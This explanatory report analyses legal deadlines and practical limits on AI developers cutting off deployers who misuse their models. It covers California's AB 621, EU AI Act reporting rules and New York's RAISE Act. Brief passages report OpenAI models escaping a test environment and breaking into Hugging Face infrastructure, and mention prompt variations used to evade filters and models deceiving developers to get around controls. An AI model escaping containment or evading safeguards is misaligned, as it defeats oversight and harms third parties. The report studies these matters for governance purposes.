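# How fast AI developers must cut off customers who misuse their models, and whether they can

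## Who can cut off whom, and when the clock starts

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models and sell access to them. Many of the buyers are businesses that build the model into their own products, such as coding tools or customer-service bots. Some of these products break the law or the seller's rules, or hurt people, and the company that trained the model can then stop supplying it. The law determines how quickly the company must do so, but how quickly it can is largely a practical matter. Both depend on the company's place in the supply chain and on the event that starts the legal clock.

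The developer is the company that trained the model and controls access to it. If the developer has published the model's weights, the files needed to run it, anyone can download and run them, and the developer can no longer control access. A deployer builds a product or service on someone else's model, and an end user is a person who uses that product. The deployer's software sends requests through an API, an interface to a model running on someone else's computers. An intermediary, such as a cloud provider or reseller, often sits between the deployer and the developer. Suspension temporarily blocks access, while termination ends both the access and the contract. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) divides these roles differently, using "downstream developer" only for those who modify a model, for instance by training it further, and not for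 businesses that use it unmodified.

### The chain from developer to end user

The AI supply chain is a network in which one firm often plays several roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 model developers and used more than 13,000 public documents to identify relationships among about 9,700 organisations. Amazon appears in it as both a model developer and a cloud provider. Public documents omit private deals, and the paper's coverage is densest around the large developers. Outsiders probably know least about small deployers and resellers, where a good deal of misuse could occur.

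Routes to a model differ in who can see the traffic, whose contract binds the deployer, and who can switch access off. On the direct route, the developer has all three powers. When access runs through an intermediary, these powers are split between the developer and the intermediary, and the split varies.

| Route | Who can see the traffic | Whose terms apply | Who can switch access off |
|---|---|---|---|
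| OpenAI's own API | OpenAI | OpenAI's | OpenAI |
| Claude (Anthropic's model) on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon Web Services (AWS), which does not share stored content with Anthropic | Anthropic's for the model, AWS's for the service | AWS; Anthropic also reserves a right to suspend |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Azure | Microsoft, which does not pass prompts to OpenAI | Microsoft's | Microsoft |
| Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, which runs the model there | Microsoft handles the billing; Anthropic guarantees the service | Anthropic runs the model; Microsoft controls the Azure account |

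Bedrock, the AWS service that offers many companies' models, complicates the question of who can cut off a customer. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic sells Claude there, and customers who use it accept Anthropic's commercial terms. AWS itself sells Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, so who holds the contract depends on the model. But AWS stores and processes whatever traffic it keeps for abuse checks. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it may suspend a customer who breaks the applicable terms or fails to answer its questions. Anthropic can therefore have the right to suspend a deployer but lack the prompts that would justify doing so.

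The split can also change within months. In June 2026, AWS's *Data retention* stated that customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock had to let AWS share their data with the model's provider. By October, AWS had replaced that condition with review by its own staff and no longer passed content to any provider.

Microsoft has opposite arrangements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. For OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft monitors for abuse, its employees review flagged material, and it can throttle or suspend an account. OpenAI does not get the prompts. For Claude in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, Microsoft describes Anthropic as the model's operator and the data processor. InfoQ (2026) reported that automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's Trust and Safety team even when the customer picks the option hosted on Azure. According to a practitioner InfoQ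 quoted, one Dutch bank bars its staff from using Claude through Foundry for that reason.

The deployer knows its end users, but the developer mostly does not. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for restricting models after release, points out that a developer can identify its paying customers more easily than the users of those customers' applications. To reach those users, the developer needs identity checks and some way to share data.

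The usual arrangement is a safety identifier, a stable code that the deployer attaches to each end user's requests. The code can be a scrambled version of an internal account number, so the developer can follow and block one person without learning who it is. An intermediary can also pass the code along. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a gateway that routes requests to several companies' models and forwards the identifier to whichever provider serves each one. Where OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* apply, OpenAI may temporarily cut off a deployer's whole organisation if the deployer sends no identifiers. If the deployer does send them, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

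### Malicious, careless and compromised deployers

A malicious deployer, such as a business that sells fake sexual images of real people, intends the harm or knows of it and carries on. Warning it in advance does little good and may give it time to open another account. Cutting it off quickly and keeping it out afterwards matter most.

A careless deployer has a lawful product but controls it poorly. Williams and colleagues note that those who modify a model can unintentionally make it riskier, for example by improving an ability that has both legitimate and harmful uses. Sometimes no one in the chain had all the relevant information. *Position is Power* (2025), on the hidden instructions that steer chatbots, says that each organisation in a chain can add its own instructions, and that deployers and users are often unaware of those added by others. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026)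 adds that suppliers keep knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons, and that some risks arise only when several firms' components are combined.

If a deployer has been careless, a warning and a short time to fix the problem may end the harm sooner than a dispute would. An abrupt cut-off also harms innocent people. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a model can break the applications built on it and, in some industries, cause deaths. They recommend that developers agree on possible restrictions with customers beforehand and plan fallbacks for critical services.

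A deployer is compromised when one of its users abuses its product or someone steals its credentials. It is not malicious and may not have been careless. Under Anthropic's terms on Bedrock, the customer is still responsible for all activity under its account, and must promptly tell Anthropic if it believes that someone has compromised the account. A breach by any of the customer's users is enough for suspension. The sensible remedy is to block only that user or replace the stolen key, but OpenAI reminds deployers in *Safety checks* that repeated violations can lead to the entire organisation losing access.

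These cases can look identical to the developer. A run of requests for phishing emails might come from a criminal enterprise, a marketing tool with no filters, or an honest firm whose API key leaked. Telling them apart takes time, and a developer that acts without doing so risks warning a criminal or cutting off a victim.

### Stop deadlines, report deadlines and cure periods

A stop deadline is the time within which service to the deployer must end. Few laws set one, but a California statute on deepfake pornography allows 30 days from the receipt of evidence, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*.

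New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the most capable AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to a state office within 72 hours, according to the New York State Senate's published text. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The 72-hour deadline is for reporting the problem, not for dealing with it. A developer can meet it while leaving the deployer's account running, and closing the account, however quickly, does not remove the duty to report. The same law's 24-hour deadline, which applies where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, is also a deadline for disclosure. The report may lead an authority to step in, but the authority would need some other power to order the service to stop.

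A cure period is the time a party in breach has to put things right before a penalty or termination follows. Under Anthropic's terms on Bedrock, either side may terminate for a material breach by giving 30 days' notice, unless the other side cures the breach within that time. The contract continues during the notice period, but Anthropic can suspend access as soon as it reasonably believes that the customer or any user is breaking the usage policy. It need only make reasonable efforts to give written notice of the suspension, and it disclaims liability for the customer's losses. It can also terminate immediately where the law prohibits the service. A long cure period by itself therefore delays a cutoff only where the contract gives the developer no right to suspend access.

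Each of these periods starts at what is usually called awareness, though its definition differs from law to law. The New York period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. The Californian period starts on receipt of evidence, and the contractual period starts with a notice of breach.

### Where the time goes

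For the people whom the misuse harms, the period that counts is the exposure time: the whole stretch from the start of the misuse until it ends. It has five parts, which add up:

exposure time = time to detect + time to trace + time to decide + time to switch off + time to prevent return

Detection time is how long it takes the developer, or someone who tells it, to notice that something is wrong. Part of this delay is unavoidable, because some misuse shows only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. Checking each request in isolation could miss the pattern.

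Tracing means linking the bad traffic to a deployer and, if possible, to one of its end users. If the traffic comes through an intermediary, this can require another company's records. Deciding covers human review, any warnings and a judgement about what kind of deployer is involved. Switching off is the technical step, which on the developer's own API can be as simple as returning an error to the next request.

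A developer can announce a ban quickly without preventing the customer from returning. OpenAI tells deployers that blocking an identifier works only if they also stop the blocked user from opening a new account, and a banned deployer can try to do the same with the developer. OpenAI's temporary restrictions for suspicious cybersecurity activity last seven days, after which a deployer that has changed nothing could start again without needing a new account.

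O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up, a scheme they took from incident response in cybersecurity. Monitoring corresponds to detecting and tracing, execution to deciding and switching off, and follow-up includes keeping the offender out. Preparation happens before any misuse begins and makes the later stages faster. The order can vary, because a developer that is slow to trace misuse can still act quickly if it is willing to restrict innocent customers too. In one of their imagined cases, a developer cannot tell who is behind a wave of attacks, so it limits the number of prompts per hour for nearly all customers and takes several months to identify the culprits.

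A hypothetical case shows how the parties' roles and the legal deadlines fit together. A deployer buys access to a model directly from its developer and uses the model to write extortion messages to companies the deployer has hacked.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Part of the exposure time | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The misuse begins | | |
| 12 April | The developer's monitoring flags a pattern | Detect | 42 |
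| 15 April | Staff match the pattern to the deployer; a victim's lawyer sends evidence the same day | Trace | 3 |
| 19 April | A review panel decides on suspension | Decide | 4 |
| 20 April | The developer disables the deployer's keys and sends a notice of breach | Switch off | 1 |
| 4 May | The developer closes a second account, which the deployer had opened under another name on 24 April | Prevent return | 14 |

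The exposure time is 64 days, with a four-day lull in April. Suppose one law requires a report within 72 hours of a reasonable belief, another requires the service to stop within 30 days of receiving evidence, and the contract has a 30-day cure period. The developer meets every deadline. It files the report on 17 April, a day before it is due. The service must stop by 15 May, and it has stopped for good by 4 May. The cure period runs until 20 May, but access is already off.

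No clock ran during the first 45 days. Even if the developer had permanently cut off the deployer on 15 April, as soon as it knew, those 45 days of misuse would still have happened. If its monitoring had taken 142 days to flag the pattern instead of 42, everything after that would have happened 100 days later and the exposure time would have risen to 164 days, but the developer would still have met every deadline. These rules don't penalize slow detection. If anything, they give the developer a mild reason not to look too hard, since each discovery starts a clock.

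Under the New York wording, a developer cannot delay the 72-hour clock by declining to reach a formal conclusion, because facts that support a reasonable belief are enough to start it. But the clock doesn't start until the developer learns those facts, and the reporting clause sets no deadline for finding them. Other law, such as negligence, may still apply to a company that failed to look.

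## Laws that require a developer to stop serving a deployer

California's AB 621, a law on sexual deepfakes that took effect on 1 January 2026, comes closest to giving a developer a 30-day deadline to cut off a customer. Its text never mentions AI models or the companies that train them. The law presumes that a company that misses the deadline knowingly or recklessly helped with the deepfakes, and the company must rebut that presumption to avoid liability.

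### The 30-day notice

Since 2019, section 1708.86 of California's Civil Code has allowed people to sue anyone who creates and shares sexual deepfakes of them. David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, relied on it in August 2024 when he sued over 16 "nudification" websites, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes. A year and a half later, Chiu told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that 11 of the sites had shut down, at least in California, but his office was still trying to serve one defendant.

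Operators of deepfake sites are often fictitious companies beyond the reach of Californian law, according to *AB 621* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill, which Chiu sponsored, therefore targets the legitimate businesses that these sites depend on. It extends liability to anyone who knowingly facilitates the deepfakes or recklessly aids or abets them.

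Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), the 30 days start only if the warning comes from a person shown in the deepfakes or from a public prosecutor, such as the state attorney general or a city attorney. A warning from a victim's lawyer would presumably count as coming from the victim, although that isn't in the text. Warnings from journalists and researchers don't start the 30 days.

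The sender must use the company's customer-service email address or another designated channel, if the company displays one prominently on its website. The message must name the deepfake service, describe in general terms what the company supplies to it, and give the sender's contact details. The company may use those details only to ask for information it needs to act. The sender doesn't have to supply an account number, so the company must match the service to a customer itself.

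The evidence must also be "sufficient to demonstrate" that the company is supplying the service and that the service is breaking the law. The company must at first judge this itself. If it wrongly rejects the evidence as insufficient, it may learn of its mistake only from a court, long after the 30 days have passed.

Prosecutors can meet these requirements more easily than victims can, because a city attorney's office at least has investigators. A victim must name the website to send a valid notice, but Chiu told Mantzarlis that it is almost impossible to determine which website made a given image. Even victims who can name the website will seldom know whose model it uses.

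Within 30 days of receiving the evidence, the company must take "all necessary steps" to stop providing the services that keep the deepfake service running. A court can extend the deadline only if a law-enforcement investigation or operation needs more time. Police might, for example, want a site left online while they identify its owners. A company cannot get an extension because it is struggling to trace the account.

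Meeting the 30-day limit doesn't rule out liability either. It determines only whether the presumption applies, and the law contains no safe harbour for companies that act in time. A company that knew what its customer was doing before any notice arrived could still face a claim for knowing facilitation, so a developer whose own monitoring has already found the abuse can't rely on the 30 days as a grace period.

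A victim who wins can recover the defendant's gains from the deepfakes, plus either actual losses or between $1,500 and $50,000 for each work. The $50,000 limit rises to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice, and the victim can also recover punitive damages and legal fees. A prosecutor can seek $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 with malice, without proving that anyone was harmed. By comparison, the maximum under the state's general unfair-competition law is $2,500.

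It is unclear how many violations of AB 621 a late cut-off amounts to. AB 1705, a Californian bill on pornographic websites, would have counted each full day that offending content stayed up as a separate violation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1705* (2026), which analysed the bill as introduced. AB 621 has no such rule. A month of API traffic could cost a developer far more than the customer ever paid if a court counted every image as a violation, whereas $25,000 for each ignored notice would be a minor expense for a large company.

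The law exempts conduct that federal law protects. It also exempts internet access providers from liability for merely carrying traffic. Other exceptions, such as those for court proceedings and newsworthy material, will rarely help a company that sells access to a model.

A hypothetical notice shows the difficulties. A company sells an image model through an API, and on 1 March 2027 a woman emails its support address. She names a website that made a fake nude of her, says the company's model generates the site's pictures, and gives her phone number. She attaches the image and a page where the site's operator boasts of using the model. The thirtieth day after her email is 31 March.

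The site's name isn't in the company's customer records. Staff upload a harmless test picture to the site, note the time, and search the company's logs for a matching request. By 9 March they find an account registered to a photo-editing business, and the next day they disable its keys. On 20 March the site is working again through a second account.

AB 621 requires the company to stop serving the deepfake service under any account name, so banning the first account is not enough. If staff find and close the second account by 31 March, no presumption arises. If the site is still using the model on 1 April, the woman or a prosecutor can sue with the presumption in their favour. A defence that the company did everything it reasonably could may fail, because the legislature wrote "necessary" rather than "reasonable", which is a harder standard to meet. A company that kept no logs could not have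 run the test, and AB 621 makes no exception for that.

### Whether the law reaches a model API

The people behind AB 621 seem to have been thinking mainly of companies other than AI developers. The Assembly committee's example of an enabling business was a payment processor. In August 2025 a group of state attorneys general wrote to search and payment companies about deepfake tools, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta to Companies*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also wrote to 12 leading AI companies that week, but about sexual conversations between chatbots and children.

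The wording nonetheless fits a model API well. AB 621 covers anyone who provides a service that "enables the ongoing operation" of a deepfake service, and a nudification site without a model has nothing to sell. A model can still enable a site's operation even if the operator could switch to a competitor's model within hours, because a site can also replace its payment processor, and the committee plainly wanted payment processors covered.

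A bigger gap concerns sites that run a downloaded model on their own or rented computers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 621* (2025) says open-source models have made nudification cheap and accessible. It also reports that TechNet, a technology industry group, told the Senate that negotiations had limited the bill to ongoing services and excluded companies with no contract left to end. A developer that published its weights and supplies nothing further therefore seems to fall outside the 30-day rule. TechNet still opposed the bill because it objected to the core mechanism, which is lawsuits against companies that fail to stop service within 30 days.

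The federal exemption raises a separate difficulty. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects online services from liability for content that someone else provided. The Assembly committee thought that nudification sites probably fall outside it because they create the images themselves. It expected courts to decide case by case whether Section 230 protects the businesses that enable those sites. The committee cited one ruling that refused protection to platforms that processed payments for illegal casino apps, but also another that a website doesn't become responsible for unlawful content merely by offering "neutral tools".

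Section 230 seems to offer a model developer only weak protection, although a court could disagree. The developer could cite the second precedent and argue that its API is a neutral tool that the deployer misused. But the developer's model produced the image, so the developer looks much more like a creator of content than an app store or a bank does.

The law's definition of a "deepfake pornography service" probably excludes more services than Section 230 does. As introduced, the bill covered any service that creates sexual deepfakes. An amendment proposed in March 2025 narrowed this to services whose "primary purpose" is creating them, and the enacted text keeps that limit.

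Many tools that can make these images have some other apparent purpose. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps from Apple's and Google's stores and found that 109 could produce nonconsensual nudes, Indicator reported. The apps are marketed as playful photo editors. According to the Assembly committee's analysis of AB 1705, people made about 3 million sexualised images with Grok, xAI's general-purpose chatbot, in the 11 days to 8 January 2026, and about 23,000 of them depicted children. Grok also answers questions and writes text, so it would be hard to call making those images its primary purpose.

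AB 621 doesn't specify how to determine a service's purpose. The share of requests for nudity would be a better test than the operator's advertising, because any nudification site could call itself a photo editor to escape the law. A developer with access to the traffic could measure that share. The law gives some support to this approach, since an operator can't defend itself by displaying a notice that forbids users to make images of people without their consent.

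The general rule against knowingly facilitating deepfakes still applies outside the definition, but the presumption and the 30-day deadline do not. A developer that learns a customer's face-swapping app makes nudes therefore has good reason to act but no deadline. The deadline mainly affects malicious deployers rather than careless or compromised ones.

### How prosecutors used the law in 2026

Within weeks, California Attorney General Bonta cited the amended section 1708.86 against an AI developer over its own product. *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) summarises the letter, which he sent on 16 January 2026. Relying on section 1708.86 among other laws, Bonta demanded that xAI immediately stop creating, sharing or facilitating deepfake images, and confirm within five days what steps it was taking. CalMatters (2026) reported that Bonta welcomed xAI's recent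 restrictions on Grok but found their effect unclear. The announcement doesn't mention the 30-day procedure, which applies to companies that supply someone else's deepfake service, whereas xAI ran Grok itself.

Apple and Google were in a position closer to that of a developer with a bad customer when Chiu sent them letters in mid-July 2026. He named 13 apps, eight on Apple's store and five on Google's, and told the companies to stop working with the apps' makers. His accusation of "knowingly facilitating or recklessly aiding" the sale of the images closely follows AB 621. But the statutory period is 30 days, and Chiu gave the companies 28, according to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026). It is also doubtful that the apps meet the definition, since their makers, according to TechSpot, advertised them primarily as face-swapping tools.

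Chiu tried to avoid Section 230 by focusing on payments. Apple and Google process the apps' sales and keep a share, so he could accuse them of profiting from the images as well as hosting the apps. A developer that charges for each image its model generates could face the same argument.

Both companies acted well within the 28 days. Engadget's *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* reports that by 18 July Apple had removed three of the apps and was closing their makers' accounts, and had told the makers of four others to fix violations or face removal. Google said it had deleted hundreds of nudification apps, including the five that Chiu had flagged, according to the same article. These figures imply that eight of the 13 apps were gone within days. Malwarebytes counted ten still available, apparently because it left out Google's removals. The stores had an easier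 task than a model developer would, because the letters named apps in their own catalogues and no one had to trace anything.

In September 2026, Chiu took a different legal route in a letter to Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The Tech Transparency Project, a research group, had found 332 advertisements on the two platforms containing apparent AI-generated sexual abuse imagery of children. Of these, 182 led to apps that the group had confirmed could undress people or put them into sex videos. *Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Chiu, 2026) relied on a federal duty to report such material and on unfair-competition law, and did not cite section 1708.86. It asked Meta for a written response within 28 days.

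AB 621's limit on who can send a notice also excludes people who have evidence of misuse, such as the researchers in that episode. They had reported 129 active advertisements to Meta, which took at least a week to review them and decided that 73 broke no rule. If they had sent the same evidence to a developer whose model powered one of the apps, the 30 days would not have started, because they were neither depicted in the images nor prosecutors.

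In December 2026, Sherman (2026) was still urging state attorneys general to hold the two app stores to account in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*. Sherman, who campaigns for the women's rights group UltraViolet, cited a WIRED investigation of more than 400 apps that could be used to make deepfakes. In the letters described here, prosecutors do not accuse any company of supplying a model to another firm's nudification service. They have shown that they will pursue companies further up the supply chain, but the letters don't settle whether a model API counts as an enabling service.

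### Stop rules in the EU, China, Texas and US federal law

The EU's AI Act sets one numerical limit, but it usually applies to the product, not to the supply of the model. The Act also uses "deployer" differently from this report. If a business builds a tool for screening job applicants on someone else's model and sells it under its own name, the Act calls that business the "provider" of the tool and the employer who uses it the "deployer".

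Article 20 applies to providers of high-risk systems, which include many hiring tools. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately make the system comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. The article doesn't specify a number of days. It places no duty on the developer of the underlying model unless that developer is also the provider of the high-risk system.

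Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, if a national market surveillance authority investigates a risky AI system and finds that it breaks the Act, the authority must order the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can be no later than 15 working days (about three weeks) after the order. Other EU product law may make it shorter. A company that fixes the system in time need not withdraw it. If the company does too little, the authority can ban or restrict the system. The investigation before the order doesn't count toward the 15 days and can take much longer.

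Article 93 lets the European Commission request that the developer of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the Commission can fine a developer that fails to comply. But the article sets no fixed deadline, and the remedy applies to the model as a whole. Withdrawing a model from the entire EU market to stop one abusive customer would be grossly disproportionate.

The two articles also have different start dates. The Commission's powers under Article 93 began to apply on 2 August 2026. Article 20 was due to apply on the same day, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it along with the other duties for high-risk AI. They would apply no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and no later than August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

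China's rules address the customer relationship much more directly. Article 14 of its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, requires a service provider that discovers a user breaking the law with its service to respond in accordance with the law and its contract, by measures such as warning the user, restricting functions, or suspending or terminating the service. The provider must also keep records and report to the authorities.

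Under the measures, providers include companies that offer generative AI through an API, and users can be organisations or individuals. A developer selling API access to a business could therefore fall under Article 14 if the service is offered to the public in mainland China. The article sets no deadline in days. It requires providers to act "promptly" against illegal content, but the sentence about users doesn't include that word. A provider can also warn a user instead of cutting them off. Article 14 comes closest to an express duty to deal with a bad customer, but AB 621 sets a firmer deadline.

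Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the attorney general to notify a company of an alleged violation and wait 60 days before suing. The attorney general can't sue if, within that time, the company fixes the violation, documents how it did so and changes its internal policies to prevent it from happening again. The company doesn't have to stop serving anyone during this cure period.

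Few developers are likely to need those 60 days because of a customer's actions, since the Texas prohibitions depend largely on the intentions of whoever develops or deploys the system. For sexual deepfakes of adults, for instance, the Act forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing unlawful material. That test is even narrower than California's "primary purpose", and a company selling a general image model would hardly ever meet it.

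The shortest of these periods is in the federal Take It Down Act. Since 19 May 2026, covered platforms have had to remove a nonconsensual intimate image, real or AI-generated, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or someone acting for them. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The rule mainly covers public services whose primary function is to carry users' content, such as social networks. A model API isn't such a service, but a developer that also runs a social network must comply on that network. A platform can meet the deadline even if the app that made the image keeps making others.

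Of the rules compared here, only AB 621 sets a number of days for ending service to a particular customer. It covers one kind of abuse, and it binds a model developer only if courts accept that an API enables the customer's service. For other misuse, such as fraud or hacking, none of these laws gives the developer a fixed deadline for cutting off a deployer.

| Law | Who is bound | What starts the clock | How long it runs | What must stop |
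|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 621 | Anyone whose service enables a deepfake pornography service; probably includes a developer selling API access | Receipt of sufficient evidence from a depicted person or public prosecutor | 30 days; a court may extend it for law enforcement | Supply to the deepfake service |
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Provider of a high-risk system, often the business that built the product | Reason to think that the system breaks the Act | "Immediately"; no number | The violation, by repair, withdrawal, disabling or recall |
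| EU AI Act, Article 79 | Company responsible for the system | Order from a national authority | Set by the authority; at most 15 working days | The violation, by correction, withdrawal or recall |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Developer of a general-purpose model | Request from the European Commission | No fixed period | Possibly the model's availability in the EU |
| China, interim measures, Article 14 | Provider of a public generative AI service, including through an API | Discovery that a user is breaking the law | No number | The user's illegal activity; suspension and termination are among the options |
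| Texas, Responsible AI Governance Act | Developer or deployer accused of a violation | Notice from the attorney general | 60 days to cure | The violation, if the company wants to avoid a suit |
| US Take It Down Act | Mainly platforms for user content | Valid removal request | 48 hours | Display of the image and known identical copies |

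## Deadlines for reporting an incident or a breach

A developer whose customer commits fraud or hacks a company has no fixed deadline for cutting that customer off, but it may have only a few days to tell a regulator. Four sets of AI rules in the EU, California and New York set deadlines for these reports, ranging from 24 hours to 15 days. They define a reportable incident so differently that a developer can be required to report the same misuse in the EU but not in New York.

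### The EU code for the most capable models

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. The Act sets no number of days. Specific deadlines are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that haven't signed have the same legal duty and must show in another way that they meet it.

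Under the code, a developer has two days to report an incident if its model's involvement led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

The five days start when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, which can be long after the incident. A developer that reads about a ransomware attack on a hospital has nothing to report if it has no reason to think its model was involved. If its staff later find the attacker's requests in their logs, the five days start then. The developer doesn't have to prove that the model caused the breach, because a reasonable likelihood is enough.

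A deployer's misuse of a model seems to qualify as a serious incident. The code covers indirect as well as direct involvement, lists cyberattacks among the breaches, and counts use of a model by people other than its developer. But the harm must be serious, so a customer running a spam service would probably not count. An attack that the developer stopped before it did any damage would probably not count either. The code treats that as a near miss, which the developer has to mention only if it seems connected to a serious incident.

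The Act's definition refers to an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system. A model that writes working attack code for a criminal who asked for it hasn't malfunctioned. "Incident" is probably broad enough to cover the case, but a developer could dispute that.

The best-known report so far concerns an incident that involved no customer. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal security evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told both the public and the AI Office. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider that incident reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

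The first report must cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It must also state what the developer has done or plans to do in response, including any suspension of a customer, and anything the developer recommends that the authorities do. The developer can note what it doesn't yet know and leave the analysis of root causes until later. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. It must then send a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

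Cutting off the deployer may not resolve the incident. Under the code, an incident is resolved only when the developer has taken steps to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks from its model. If the deployer got past the model's safeguards with a trick that other customers could copy, the developer would still have to address that risk after closing the account.

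The code also makes it harder for a developer to avoid triggering a reporting deadline by not looking for incidents. Signatories must monitor their models after release and review police reports, news, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell businesses that build on their models how to report incidents to them. A signatory that ignores these sources breaches the code even if no reporting deadline has been triggered. However, police reports and news stories mostly reveal incidents that someone else has already noticed.

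The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It sent model developers its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a press report that by late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. Those questions suggest the Commission didn't yet have a complete count, although it may have been checking what the companies had told it.

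### High-risk products in the EU

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act sets a separate reporting rule for high-risk systems such as hiring tools. The system's provider, usually the business that built the product, must report a serious incident to the national authority as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. It must report at the latest 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries.

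Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it covers almost nothing yet. A postponement of the high-risk rules, which the Commission proposed in 2025, became law in July 2026. The amended text, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, leaves Article 73 alone but delays three sections of the Act's third chapter, including the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), those sections start to apply on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a provider can argue that no system is legally high-risk and that it has nothing to report. This is an inference from how the articles fit together, as the regulation doesn't state it explicitly.

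Once the rule takes effect, the 15-day deadline may start before the provider knows of the incident. It runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" (here, the organisation that uses the product) becomes aware of it. For example, an employer might learn on 1 March 2028 that its hiring tool has unlawfully rejected disabled applicants, but tell the tool's maker only on 11 March. If the employer's awareness counts, the maker has five days left. A business that sells such a tool therefore needs a contract that requires its customers to report problems at once.

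Misuse of a high-risk product can count as a reportable incident, because Article 73 includes incidents that lead to harm indirectly. Article 73 wouldn't apply if an attacker hijacked an ordinary coding assistant, because coding assistants aren't normally high-risk. The model's developer has to report only if it is also the provider of the high-risk system. In that case, the report usually goes to the AI Office instead of a national authority. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this change among the main effects of the July amendments.

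### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The 15 days start from "discovering" the incident, according to the statutory text published by CounselStack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

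New York's RAISE Act borrows some of California's key definitions but cuts the ordinary reporting limit to 72 hours, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* points out. The reporting period can also start sooner, because a developer needs only a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A developer with strong but unconfirmed evidence would have to report in New York but could argue in California that it hadn't yet discovered an incident.

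Most misuse by deployers falls outside both laws. The definitions in the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* cover four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

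A customer's misuse would normally have to fall under "catastrophic risk". That term covers only a single incident in which the model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

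The wording about human oversight narrows the definition considerably. If a gang used a deployer's product to steal $2 billion, choosing each target and approving each step, the theft would probably fall outside the definition because the gang was supervising the model. The same theft could trigger a report if the gang let the model run unattended. The rule makes sense in a law about dangerous autonomy, but it is a poor way to find out about criminal customers.

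The 24-hour rule also applies only to critical safety incidents. If a deployer's user plans to kill one person with the model's help, the plan creates an imminent risk of death but is not a critical safety incident, so the rule doesn't cover it. Other laws or the developer's own policy might still lead the developer to call the police.

New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to report and $3 million for each later one, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Whether New York's law and California's SB 53 cover a developer depends on how much computing power it used for training, which companies don't always publish. In January 2026, xAI and OpenAI were the only publicly known developers that SB 53 covered, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026).

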